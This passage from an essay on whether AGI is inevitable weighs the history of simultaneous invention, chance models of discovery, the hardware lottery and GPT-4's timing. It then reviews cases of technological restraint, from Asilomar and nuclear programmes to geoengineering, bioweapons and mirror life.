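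AlgorithmWatch doesn't show that this has happened. It complains in its own paper that Open Philanthropy's technology fellowship placed someone with a US senator who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy, so not all the money went to alignment. But funding AI policy isn't the same as funding restraint. Grace's account of a near-taboo on slowing AI suggests that before 2023 few people in the field were asking for money to slow it.

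### Forecasts that already include human choices

Forecasters who give AGI an 80% chance of being built may have thought hard about voters, investors and treaties, and concluded that people probably won't choose to stop developing it. Such a forecast isn't determinist, because people still have a choice even when someone confidently predicts what they will choose.

The reply works, but a forecast that includes people's expected choices can't then serve as a reason for them not to choose differently. For example, a doctor might expect 80% of her patients who smoke to keep smoking. She would be wrong to conclude that quitting is impossible, and it would be a worse mistake to stop advising patients to quit.

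Treating a high probability that AGI will be built as evidence that it can't be stopped can be a large mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the major powers try to stop AGI together, that half of such attempts succeed, and that AGI is otherwise certain to be built. The chance that AGI is built is then 95%, mainly because the powers probably won't try to stop it. An adviser who hears "95%" may tell the government that AGI is practically unstoppable. But if the powers did try, the chance would be 50%. If AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe once built, trying would halve the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%.

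Forecasts of catastrophe can also affect whether the catastrophe happens. Nielsen points out that any sufficiently strong argument that AI will cause extinction will probably lead people to act in ways that prevent it. A forecaster who makes such an argument has to guess how persuasive it will be, and if it persuades enough people, the forecast may later look like a false alarm.

It would help if forecasters gave two probabilities, one for AGI under the policies they expect and one for AGI if the major powers made a determined joint effort to prevent it. People who accept the conditional inevitability claim can expect a large gap between the two probabilities, while those who hold the strong claim should expect the gap to close eventually.

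## How far the course of invention depends on choice and accident

People who expect that gap to close usually appeal to the history of invention. If several people tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, stopping one of them only changes who gets the credit. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked a similar question about evolution in 1989. He wondered whether we would get anything like the animals we know if we replayed the tape of life, and he thought we would not. Nobody can rerun the history of technology either, but sociologists, historians and economists have found some partial substitutes.

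### Inventions with several inventors

The classic evidence for the inevitability of invention comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922), which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched the years from 1420 to 1901 and found at least six men who claimed to have put electric power on rails. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

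The sociologist Robert Merton went further: he thought that these "multiples" were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The condition about attention matters for AGI because a treaty against building it would try to remove that attention.

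In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice that a patent application would follow) for a nearly identical design. Barnett and colleagues note that the patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Brian Potter gives other examples of simultaneous invention in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, including the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies, nearly all of which had two or more inventors at about the same time.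 He writes that many of the exceptions came from laboratory accidents.

These cases show that the world could have done without Bell, but not that it could have done without the things he and Gray had in common, such as a telegraph industry eager to pay for improvements. Mokyr (2001) makes this objection in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*. He asks whether other cultures would eventually have developed the lightbulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and basically answers no. He also believes that without the West, humanity would probably never have had digital computers. That is a bold claim to base on history, which has happened only once. Even if it is true, that luck is now behind us, because computers exist and engineers all over the world know how to program them.

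Civilisations that had no contact are a better test, since they had no common industry, such as the telegraph, to draw on. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out streets in grids around plazas, wore dyed cotton and employed officials to collect taxes. *Progression of the Inevitable* treats such parallels as one of the main types of evidence for inevitability.

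Anyone who looks for similarities between two large societies will find some, though, and these two also differed greatly. The Aztecs had no iron tools or ocean-going ships. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but apparently never on carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them. The parallels are evidence that farming peoples tend to end up with cities and bureaucracies. They are much weaker evidence about timing, since cities appeared in Mesopotamia two thousand years or more before they appeared in Mexico.

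### Simonton's chance model

A list of multiples, however long, leaves out the discoveries that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed how misleading this can be by treating discovery as a matter of chance. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts many independent attempts, each with a small chance of success. The number of successes then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of successes is μ, the share of possible discoveries that people make exactly *k* times is

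P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

When μ is 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%. An observer would not see the discoveries that nobody made. Of the rest, 42% would be multiples, so the observer could easily but wrongly conclude that someone else would have made nearly every discovery if its discoverer had not.

| Average successes (μ) | Nobody succeeds | One succeeds | Two or more succeed | Multiples among discoveries made |
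|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

The historical record looks more like the second row than the last. Merton counted 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared these figures with a thousand blindfolded people reaching for a thousand apples, which is the case where μ is 1. On average, two hands would meet on 184 apples, three on 61 and four on 15. If μ were 5, multiples with three discoverers would outnumber those with two.

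But the model assumes that people keep trying after somebody has succeeded. In practice most stop when they hear the news, so a discovery made once in 1850 might have had several more discoverers by 1870 if the news had not spread. The historical record therefore understates how replaceable discoverers are, and the 37% is not an estimate of how much humanity will never discover.

The model also gives every discovery the same average. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analysed more than 40 million journal articles and found a long tail that a single Poisson distribution doesn't explain. It counted two papers as a multiple if each had independently displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. This method may count some papers that didn't make the same discovery, because two papers can make the same predecessor obsolete for different reasons. Still, we would expect a long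 tail if scientists pursue some discoveries much harder than others.

Suppose 90% of possible discoveries are obscure, with a μ of 0.1, and the other 10% are sought-after, with a μ of 9.1, so that the average is still 1. People would miss about 90% of the obscure discoveries but only about one in 9,000 of the sought-after ones. If AGI is feasible, it is surely one of the sought-after ones.

However, μ depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. If governments prevented nine out of ten attempts at something with a μ of 9.1, μ would fall to 0.91 and the chance that nobody succeeds in the same period would rise to 40%. If the remaining attempts continued at the same rate for ten times as long, μ would be back at 9.1. So if attempts continue at a steady rate despite a ban, the ban only delays the invention, though possibly for a long time.

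### How often researchers find the same thing

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy reviewed studies that tried to count all the ideas in a field, famous or not. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. Clancy infers a risk of being beaten of roughly 2.5% per project. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared databank before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on closely related structures. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. Until 2013, the US patent office held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. These proceedings led to only 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, or about 0.02% of successful applications.

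Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will within twenty years. Most papers and patents may therefore have no replacement for a long time.

Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins in the databank attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is robust, but that its smaller branches could have developed differently. He thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance people recognise only after the discovery.

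People would pursue AGI regardless of historical accident, because its importance is obvious, but some of the ideas it requires may look minor today. When Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation, and few readers could have guessed what others would build with it. Missing an idea like that could delay AGI by decades if AGI depends on it, but would hardly matter if many other ideas would also work.

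### Two wars and a hurricane

Clancy also describes times when politics cut scientists off from each other's work, which is about as close as anyone can get to running history twice. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Three economists translated the titles of papers into English and measured how similar they were. Before the war, American scientists' topics were about as similar to German scientists' topics as to one another's. The two sides' topics then grew less similar every year until the war ended, and they did not fully converge afterwards.

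The Cold War lasted longer, and Soviet mathematicians around Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold developed fields that Americans had largely neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet scientists turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more often, but Clancy finds little sign that the new ideas transformed American mathematics as a whole.

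Separated scientists clearly went in different directions, at least in the details. But where the two superpowers competed directly, they built much the same things. Both had hydrogen bombs, satellites and nuclear submarines within a few years of each other, though spies gave some help with the bomb. AGI looks much more like a hydrogen bomb than a theorem in this respect, so it seems unlikely to be overlooked.

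A much smaller accident had measurable effects too. In August 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. Economists at the University of Kent and the University of East Anglia studied the later output of 17,468 academics, including people who had been due to attend. They estimated that the cancellation prevented 76 papers from being written, according to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017). That is a loss, but political science carried on, and other people may have made many of the same points.

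### Opportunities that nobody took

The flying shuttle is a standard counterexample to Barnett and colleagues' view that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites are in place. Before John Kay patented it in 1733, a weaver passed the shuttle through the threads by hand, and weaving wide cloth took two people. With Kay's device, the weaver jerked a cord that shot the shuttle across the loom. The historian Anton Howes points out that the device required little more than wood and string, and people had been weaving for thousands of years.

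Mokyr gives more examples of devices that earlier societies could have made if anyone had thought of them, including barbed wire and the wheelbarrow. Europeans seem to have begun using wheelbarrows about a thousand years after the Chinese. Mokyr concludes that useful knowledge leads to new techniques only when somebody has the idea and other people then choose to use it.

The waits can be long in advanced science as well. In a passage that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter cites a historian's finding that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. But Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were developing the same device in Moscow at about the same time. Wartime work on radar had given physicists much better microwave equipment, which may have been the missing ingredient.

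The maser illustrates a weakness in the claim about prerequisites. However long an invention took to appear, a defender of the claim can find something that was missing until shortly before, such as better equipment, higher wages or a change in the law. This makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, but also useless for prediction, because nobody can tell in advance when the last prerequisite has arrived.

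### Early leads and the hardware lottery

Accidents can also last because people build on them. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, and he used their track width for his railways without working out whether another would be better. Trains travelling at 300 kilometres per hour now run on the same gauge, as *Path Dependence* recounts. In a paper that Snarkmarket quotes, the economist Brian Arthur explained that the more people adopt a technology, the more its makers learn and improve it, which attracts more adopters. A technology with a small, accidental early lead can therefore end up with the whole market, even if it isn't the best one.

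In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that path dependence is probably quite strong, partly because inventors combine existing components and the number of combinations grows very fast. A hundred components make 161,700 possible sets of three, while a thousand make about 166 million, so inventors can try only a small fraction. But he also sees limits to path dependence. Useful combinations may be rare, many routes may lead to the same regularities of nature, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. He suspects that policy can strongly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to turn up eventually. He assumes a society that keeps improving its technology, which he calls "hardly a given".

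Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, applied similar reasoning to AI in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that an idea can win because it suits existing chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which companies designed for video games. Games need a chip that can do many simple calculations at once, and so do neural networks, which had been in and out of favour for decades. In 2012 a Google team used 1,000 ordinary machines to train a network with a billion connections. A year later another team trained one of that size on three machines with GPUs.

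So people who bought video games in the 1990s and 2000s unintentionally helped decide which kind of AI would succeed. Chipmakers have since designed hardware for neural networks, which makes it even harder to fairly test a method that needs a different kind of chip. Nobody knows whether such a method would have led to AGI sooner, later or never. Like the histories of bicycles and machine tools, the hardware lottery is better evidence that an invention could have had a different design than that it might never have been made, since engineers with another promising method would have had good reason to design chips for it.

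### What the timing of GPT-4 shows

Mechanize's best recent example of prompt invention is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained only about two years after enough computing power became available, by the founders' estimate. If they are right, chips were the main thing holding large language models back by then, and developers used them almost as soon as they could. It also suggests that OpenAI was replaceable. The basic method was public, several companies could afford the chips, and Google and Anthropic had comparable models about a year after GPT-4's release. (By that time they knew it could be done, so these weren't independent discoveries in Merton's sense.)

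The result depends on the choice of model, however. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took roughly 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. In 2012 the American supercomputer Titan could do about 1.8 × 10^16 per second, so even at a tenth of that speed it could have finished the job in about two weeks. By this rough calculation, the computing power for GPT-2 existed seven years before the model did. The bottleneck was ideas, whereas for GPT-4 it was chips. Nobody had invented the transformer in 2012, and few researchers expected much from training a huge network to predict the next word.

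Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that seven years is very short compared with the wait for the flying shuttle, and that is enough to support a claim about the long run. But for someone who wants ten more years of safety research, seven years is most of that time.

Nobody can do the same calculation for AGI, because nobody knows how much computing power it needs. If it needs only larger versions of current systems, the wait after the chips arrive could be as short as it was for GPT-4. If it also needs an idea that nobody has had, the wait could be long even if the chips are already sufficient. Either wait would show only how quickly people build AGI when they are free to try. Bell and Gray were each replaceable because the other was still working. The filings of 1876 can't show how long they and everyone else who understood telegraphs would have kept an agreement to stop.

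Someone who thinks an outcome is inevitable can still care how it comes about. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, Keller, a self-described "technodeterminist", compares automation to the end of the British Empire. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its colonies. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths.

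## Technologies that were delayed, limited or given up

Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could pursue. Nobody asked Bell or Gray to give up the telephone, but people have asked scientists, companies and governments to give up many other technologies, and some agreed. Restraint has had four kinds of outcome, which are evidence for different things.

| Outcome | Examples | What it can show |
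|---|---|---|
| Never built, so far | Cloned babies; a 10-gigaton bomb | People can go without something they could probably make |
| Delayed | Some genetic engineering experiments in 1974; solar geoengineering | People can change the date |
| Built, then abandoned | South Africa's nuclear bombs; America's biological weapons | Owners can give up something that works |
| Permitted under rules | Genetic engineering since 1976; nuclear power in the United States | People can slow a technology down and steer its use |

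A feasible technology that nobody ever builds would be the best evidence against the strong inevitability claim. We can't identify one with certainty, because a technology that has gone unbuilt for fifty years may only be delayed.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, compiled the larger collection. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, often when others at the time thought they were inevitable. Maas had gathered about 160 candidate cases and warned that many needed much more investigation. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it might transfer to AGI, though he acknowledged that these ratings were subjective.

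One of Maas's examples is a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima but was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The list also includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, an AI programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is better than the interests of the people involved would lead us to expect. He doesn't claim that restraint would be easy or wise for AGI.

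AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The sawmills would fail this test, as would any product a company dropped because it was losing money. The test also excludes people who hold back purely to protect themselves, which leaves out one of the more plausible reasons for a government not to build AGI, the fear of losing control of it.

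The researchers look for a promising example and then answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value people gave up and what stopped them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports that by October 2023 they had investigated three cases and listed eleven more that seemed plausible. Jeffrey Heninger wrote all three studies, which cover nuclear power, human challenge trials and geoengineering.

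### What restraint has cost

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) found that countries made very different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In the United States, regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and new projects almost stopped.

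Heninger estimated that under better rules, American nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so switching a fifth of that from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. But coal's share of American electricity had already fallen to 20% by 2022, largely because of cheap gas, and Heninger thought nuclear power would cost about as much as gas. Nuclear power would therefore save almost no money directly compared with gas, though by his estimate it would still avoid about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage each year.

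The German figures depend less on a hypothetical set of rules, because Germany closed plants that were already running. Its government decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Heninger cites a study which found that closing about half the plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and led to 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefit from avoiding accidents and waste was about $0.2 billion. In Italy, by contrast, Giorgia Meloni's government wants to revive the nuclear industry, according to Coda Story.

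In a human challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is much quicker than waiting for them to catch it. In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger estimates that such trials could have brought forward the first covid vaccines by two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so shortening it by two months might have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion, along with roughly 100,000 lives. When Heninger compared death rates before and after the vaccines arrived, his estimate fell to 20,000 lives. He also considered a plan to expose volunteers directly to sick people, which might have saved six months, but called that estimate very speculative. Another study, described in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, put the saving at one to eight months.

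Heninger thinks the review boards that approve medical research are cautious because they get the blame if a trial goes wrong but little credit if it succeeds. But they have approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases, and the covid vaccines still arrived within a year. So people slowed a technology by a few months, and the delay may have done enormous harm.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from all three studies. The main weakness he identified in these estimates is that they measure what society lost, which may be far more than any decision-maker could have gained. An American power company, for example, isn't paid for the deaths it prevents. Korzekwa wasn't sure whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and he considered this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the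 cases show strong resistance.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

A country that builds nuclear weapons gains much of their value for itself, so the temptation to build them is easier to identify. In the 1960s many experts expected dozens of countries to have them soon. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored starting a weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (another version of Bleek's summary gives sixteen), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

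How successful nuclear restraint appears depends on which countries are counted. About two-thirds of the countries that considered nuclear weapons never got them, but only about 40% of those that launched a programme ended up without them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Promoting Dialogue Altered Nuclear Order* (2023) says that more than thirty states "initiated" programmes and ten got nuclear weapons. By Bleek's count, nearly half of those thirty-plus states never went beyond exploring the idea.

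Sweden, a neutral country near the Soviet Union, began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, concludes that by the end of the programme it could have produced them within a few years. But public opposition was rising, the weapons plans conflicted with plans for civilian nuclear power, the United States was discouraging the Swedes, and international norms against new nuclear powers were getting stronger. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968. Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, also thinks politics stopped the programme rather than a lack of technology, but he describes the outcome as "more of a moratorium than an eternal ban" because Sweden kept the ability to build a bomb. Sweden still has no nuclear weapons, though it has had allies with them since joining NATO in 2024.

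South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had assembled six of seven planned bombs and decided in 1990 to dismantle them. A declassified CIA report, *South Africa*, gives his explanation that threats in the region had receded. Many observers suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave the bombs to its successors. According to the Los Angeles Times article *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, de Klerk said that the government had also destroyed the blueprints and that the country "will never be able to build a nuclear device again". That was an exaggeration, since the people who had built the bombs still had much of the knowledge needed to build another.

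In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite gives the United States most of the credit for creating a political climate that discouraged new nuclear powers. He also describes "nuclear hedging", in which a country stops short of building a weapon but keeps the ability to do so. Some of the restraint Bleek counts is therefore easy to reverse.

Sweden and South Africa both decided against having nuclear weapons while potential enemies or their allies had them, which counts against the view that competition forces everyone to adopt a powerful weapon. But both decided after the United States had already built the bomb, so these cases can't show that the world could have avoided inventing it.

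### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Biologists had strong reasons to go ahead, because they were likely to win prizes for work with these techniques, and some later got rich from them. Yet there is no well-known case of anyone breaking the moratorium.

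The voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, but still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976, then began relaxing them within a few years as the feared harms did not appear. By 1982 Americans with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

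Asilomar is a good example of scientists pausing their research before anybody got hurt. They could do so partly because the field was small, its leaders knew one another, and a few public bodies paid for most of the work. The moratorium shows that competitors can pause together for long enough to write some rules, which is roughly what the 2023 letter on AI asked for. But it is not a precedent for giving up a technology, because the scientists always meant to start again.

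### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning people. Dozens of countries have since banned human cloning, though the United States has no federal law against it. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, so cloning a person is probably possible. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned human baby.

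However, few people strongly wanted to clone a human. Infertile couples usually have better options, and early attempts to clone animals mostly ended in failed pregnancies or sick newborns. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, another essay by Heninger, points out that no country has cloned its most effective soldiers. The clones would take about eighteen years to reach fighting age. This delay supports Barnett and colleagues' decision to set human cloning aside because its benefits come too slowly, but it doesn't explain why no rich eccentric has managed to clone a person.

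Editing the genes of embryos could let parents avoid passing on some diseases, and the changes would also pass to later generations. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until people had settled the safety questions and broadly agreed on whether to do it. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. The children benefited little, because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father's HIV from infecting his children. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later tightened its criminal law.

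Nobody else has publicly claimed to have produced a gene-edited baby since, but in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. In the same year, three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on using embryo editing to start pregnancies.

The norm against heritable gene editing deterred almost everyone who had the skills to do it, but one scientist with a small team broke it in 2018. Supporters of restraint can point out that nobody is known to have copied him since. Their opponents can reply that three children now carry edited genes, and that a ban on a relatively cheap technique only works if every laboratory in the world obeys it.

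### Solar geoengineering

The best-known proposal for solar geoengineering is to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested it in 1974. AI Impacts estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, so the benefits might be a thousand times the cost.

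But no single country would receive all of that. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year on top of its existing climate policies. Coastal cities could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company that tried it might infuriate the public. There are also risks, such as shifts in rainfall. Heninger considers these much smaller than the risks of unchecked climate change, but many climate scientists would disagree.

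Scientists did most to hold back geoengineering research. They treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper arguing for research. The number of papers published each year then rose from one or two to more than fifty by 2009. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. Between 2010 and early 2023, scientists twice tried to run one in the stratosphere, and environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous groups, helped to stop them. Governments won't use a technology that nobody has tested, and opponents resist the tests because nobody has shown that the technology is safe.

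Local opposition can still stop an experiment. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, cancelled one on making clouds more reflective, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Yes, We Should Try to Control the Weather*. But restraint has weakened since Heninger wrote. A small American company, Make Sunsets, has released balloons of sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" for them. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research that includes small outdoor experiments, and investors put $60 million into Stardust, a company developing its own particles. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering Assessing Risks in the Era of Planetary Security* (2025) argues that present governance systems are unfit to manage the trade-offs involved.

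Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has used geoengineering on a large scale. It would work within months or years, and the costs of warming are not yet very high, so governments can wait. He finds the lack of research harder to explain. The case is therefore better evidence that a scientific community can hold back a field for decades than that governments can give up a technology worth trillions.

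### Biological weapons

Bill Joy took America's decision to give up biological weapons as his model for relinquishment. President Nixon announced the decision in November 1969, after more than 25 years of work that had produced usable weapons. The incentive to keep them was fairly weak, because America already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies and germs are hard to control on a battlefield. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspectors.

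The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

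Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting the abandoned American sites in 1991.

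No country openly has a biological weapons programme today, although the US State Department says Russia and North Korea have secret ones. Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

This case is the best example for the argument that someone will always cheat, because a superpower broke a treaty for nearly twenty years and its rivals couldn't prove it. But the United States didn't restart its own offensive programme even after it learned of the violation, as it would have if competition always forced countries to match one another's weapons.

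### Mirror life

The most recent case is mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Enzymes in the body have trouble breaking down mirror-image proteins, so drugs made of them could last longer, and mirror bacteria might produce such drugs cheaply.

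In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Most of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't attack them either, so mirror bacteria might spread through soil and oceans and infect people, animals and crops. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to create mirror bacteria. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

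Several of the signers had an interest in going ahead. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. The group did not oppose mirror-image drugs, because they can't reproduce. Since then, scientists have held conferences on which research should be off limits. One difficult question is whether chemists should make a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins. It would be useful for making drugs but would remove a major obstacle to making a whole mirror cell.

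Collingridge thought people rarely learn about a technology's dangers while it is still easy to change course. With mirror life they may have done so, from theory alone. But it is much too early to call the restraint a success. Giving up something that nobody can build is easy, and few companies have money at stake. Restraint will be harder if a well-equipped laboratory can make a mirror bacterium in a year.

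### Cases that go missing, and cases that don't belong

Any list of these technologies will leave out many. Verfassungsblog's essay points out that people remember new weapons better than proposals that were never built. Some governments may have considered a technology and rejected it without leaving a public record. People also tend to assume that a technology nobody built was unworkable, even when worries about risk or reputation stopped it. Levite similarly thought that research on nuclear weapons had paid too little attention to countries that held back or reversed course.

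Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it was. In 1985 a researcher could have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, even though it was still developing them in secret.

Lists of such technologies also include some that failed for ordinary reasons. The United States worked for about fifteen years on a nuclear-powered aircraft, whose end Maas attributes to both risk and cost. When President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, it had cost about $1 billion and long-range missiles had made it largely unnecessary. The best known of America's Vietnam-era weather-control programmes, which tried to flood enemy supply routes by seeding clouds, ended in 1972 after newspapers exposed it. Maas attributes the end of these programmes to treaties, but the treaty against such methods did not open for signature until 1977.

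Early electric cars are a more disputed case. In 1900 American manufacturers made more electric cars than petrol ones. Maas attributes their decline to culture, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, thought batteries were far more likely to be the problem. He noted that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that engineering and culture can't be neatly separated, because weak batteries limited electric cars to short journeys, which helped to give them a feminine image, and better sales might have paid for better batteries.

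Batteries probably did more than ideas about masculinity to hold back early electric cars. By the 1910s petrol cars were much cheaper, could travel further and no longer needed a hand crank to start. Even if Maas is right about masculinity, the case doesn't belong on a list of restraint, because nobody decided that the world should go without electric cars and millions of buyers preferred petrol ones.

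The Tokugawa shogunate did decide to restrict firearms, but it never abolished them, and historians doubt the popular version of the story. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made that version famous in the West. Maas calls the restriction a 250-year ban, and Dafoe said that Japan's gunmakers were paid until the skill was lost. In fact, the shogunate licensed gunmakers and controlled who could own guns. Lords kept them in their armouries, and farmers had large numbers to protect their crops from deer and wild boar. The historian David Howell has described the guns of this period as largely farm tools.

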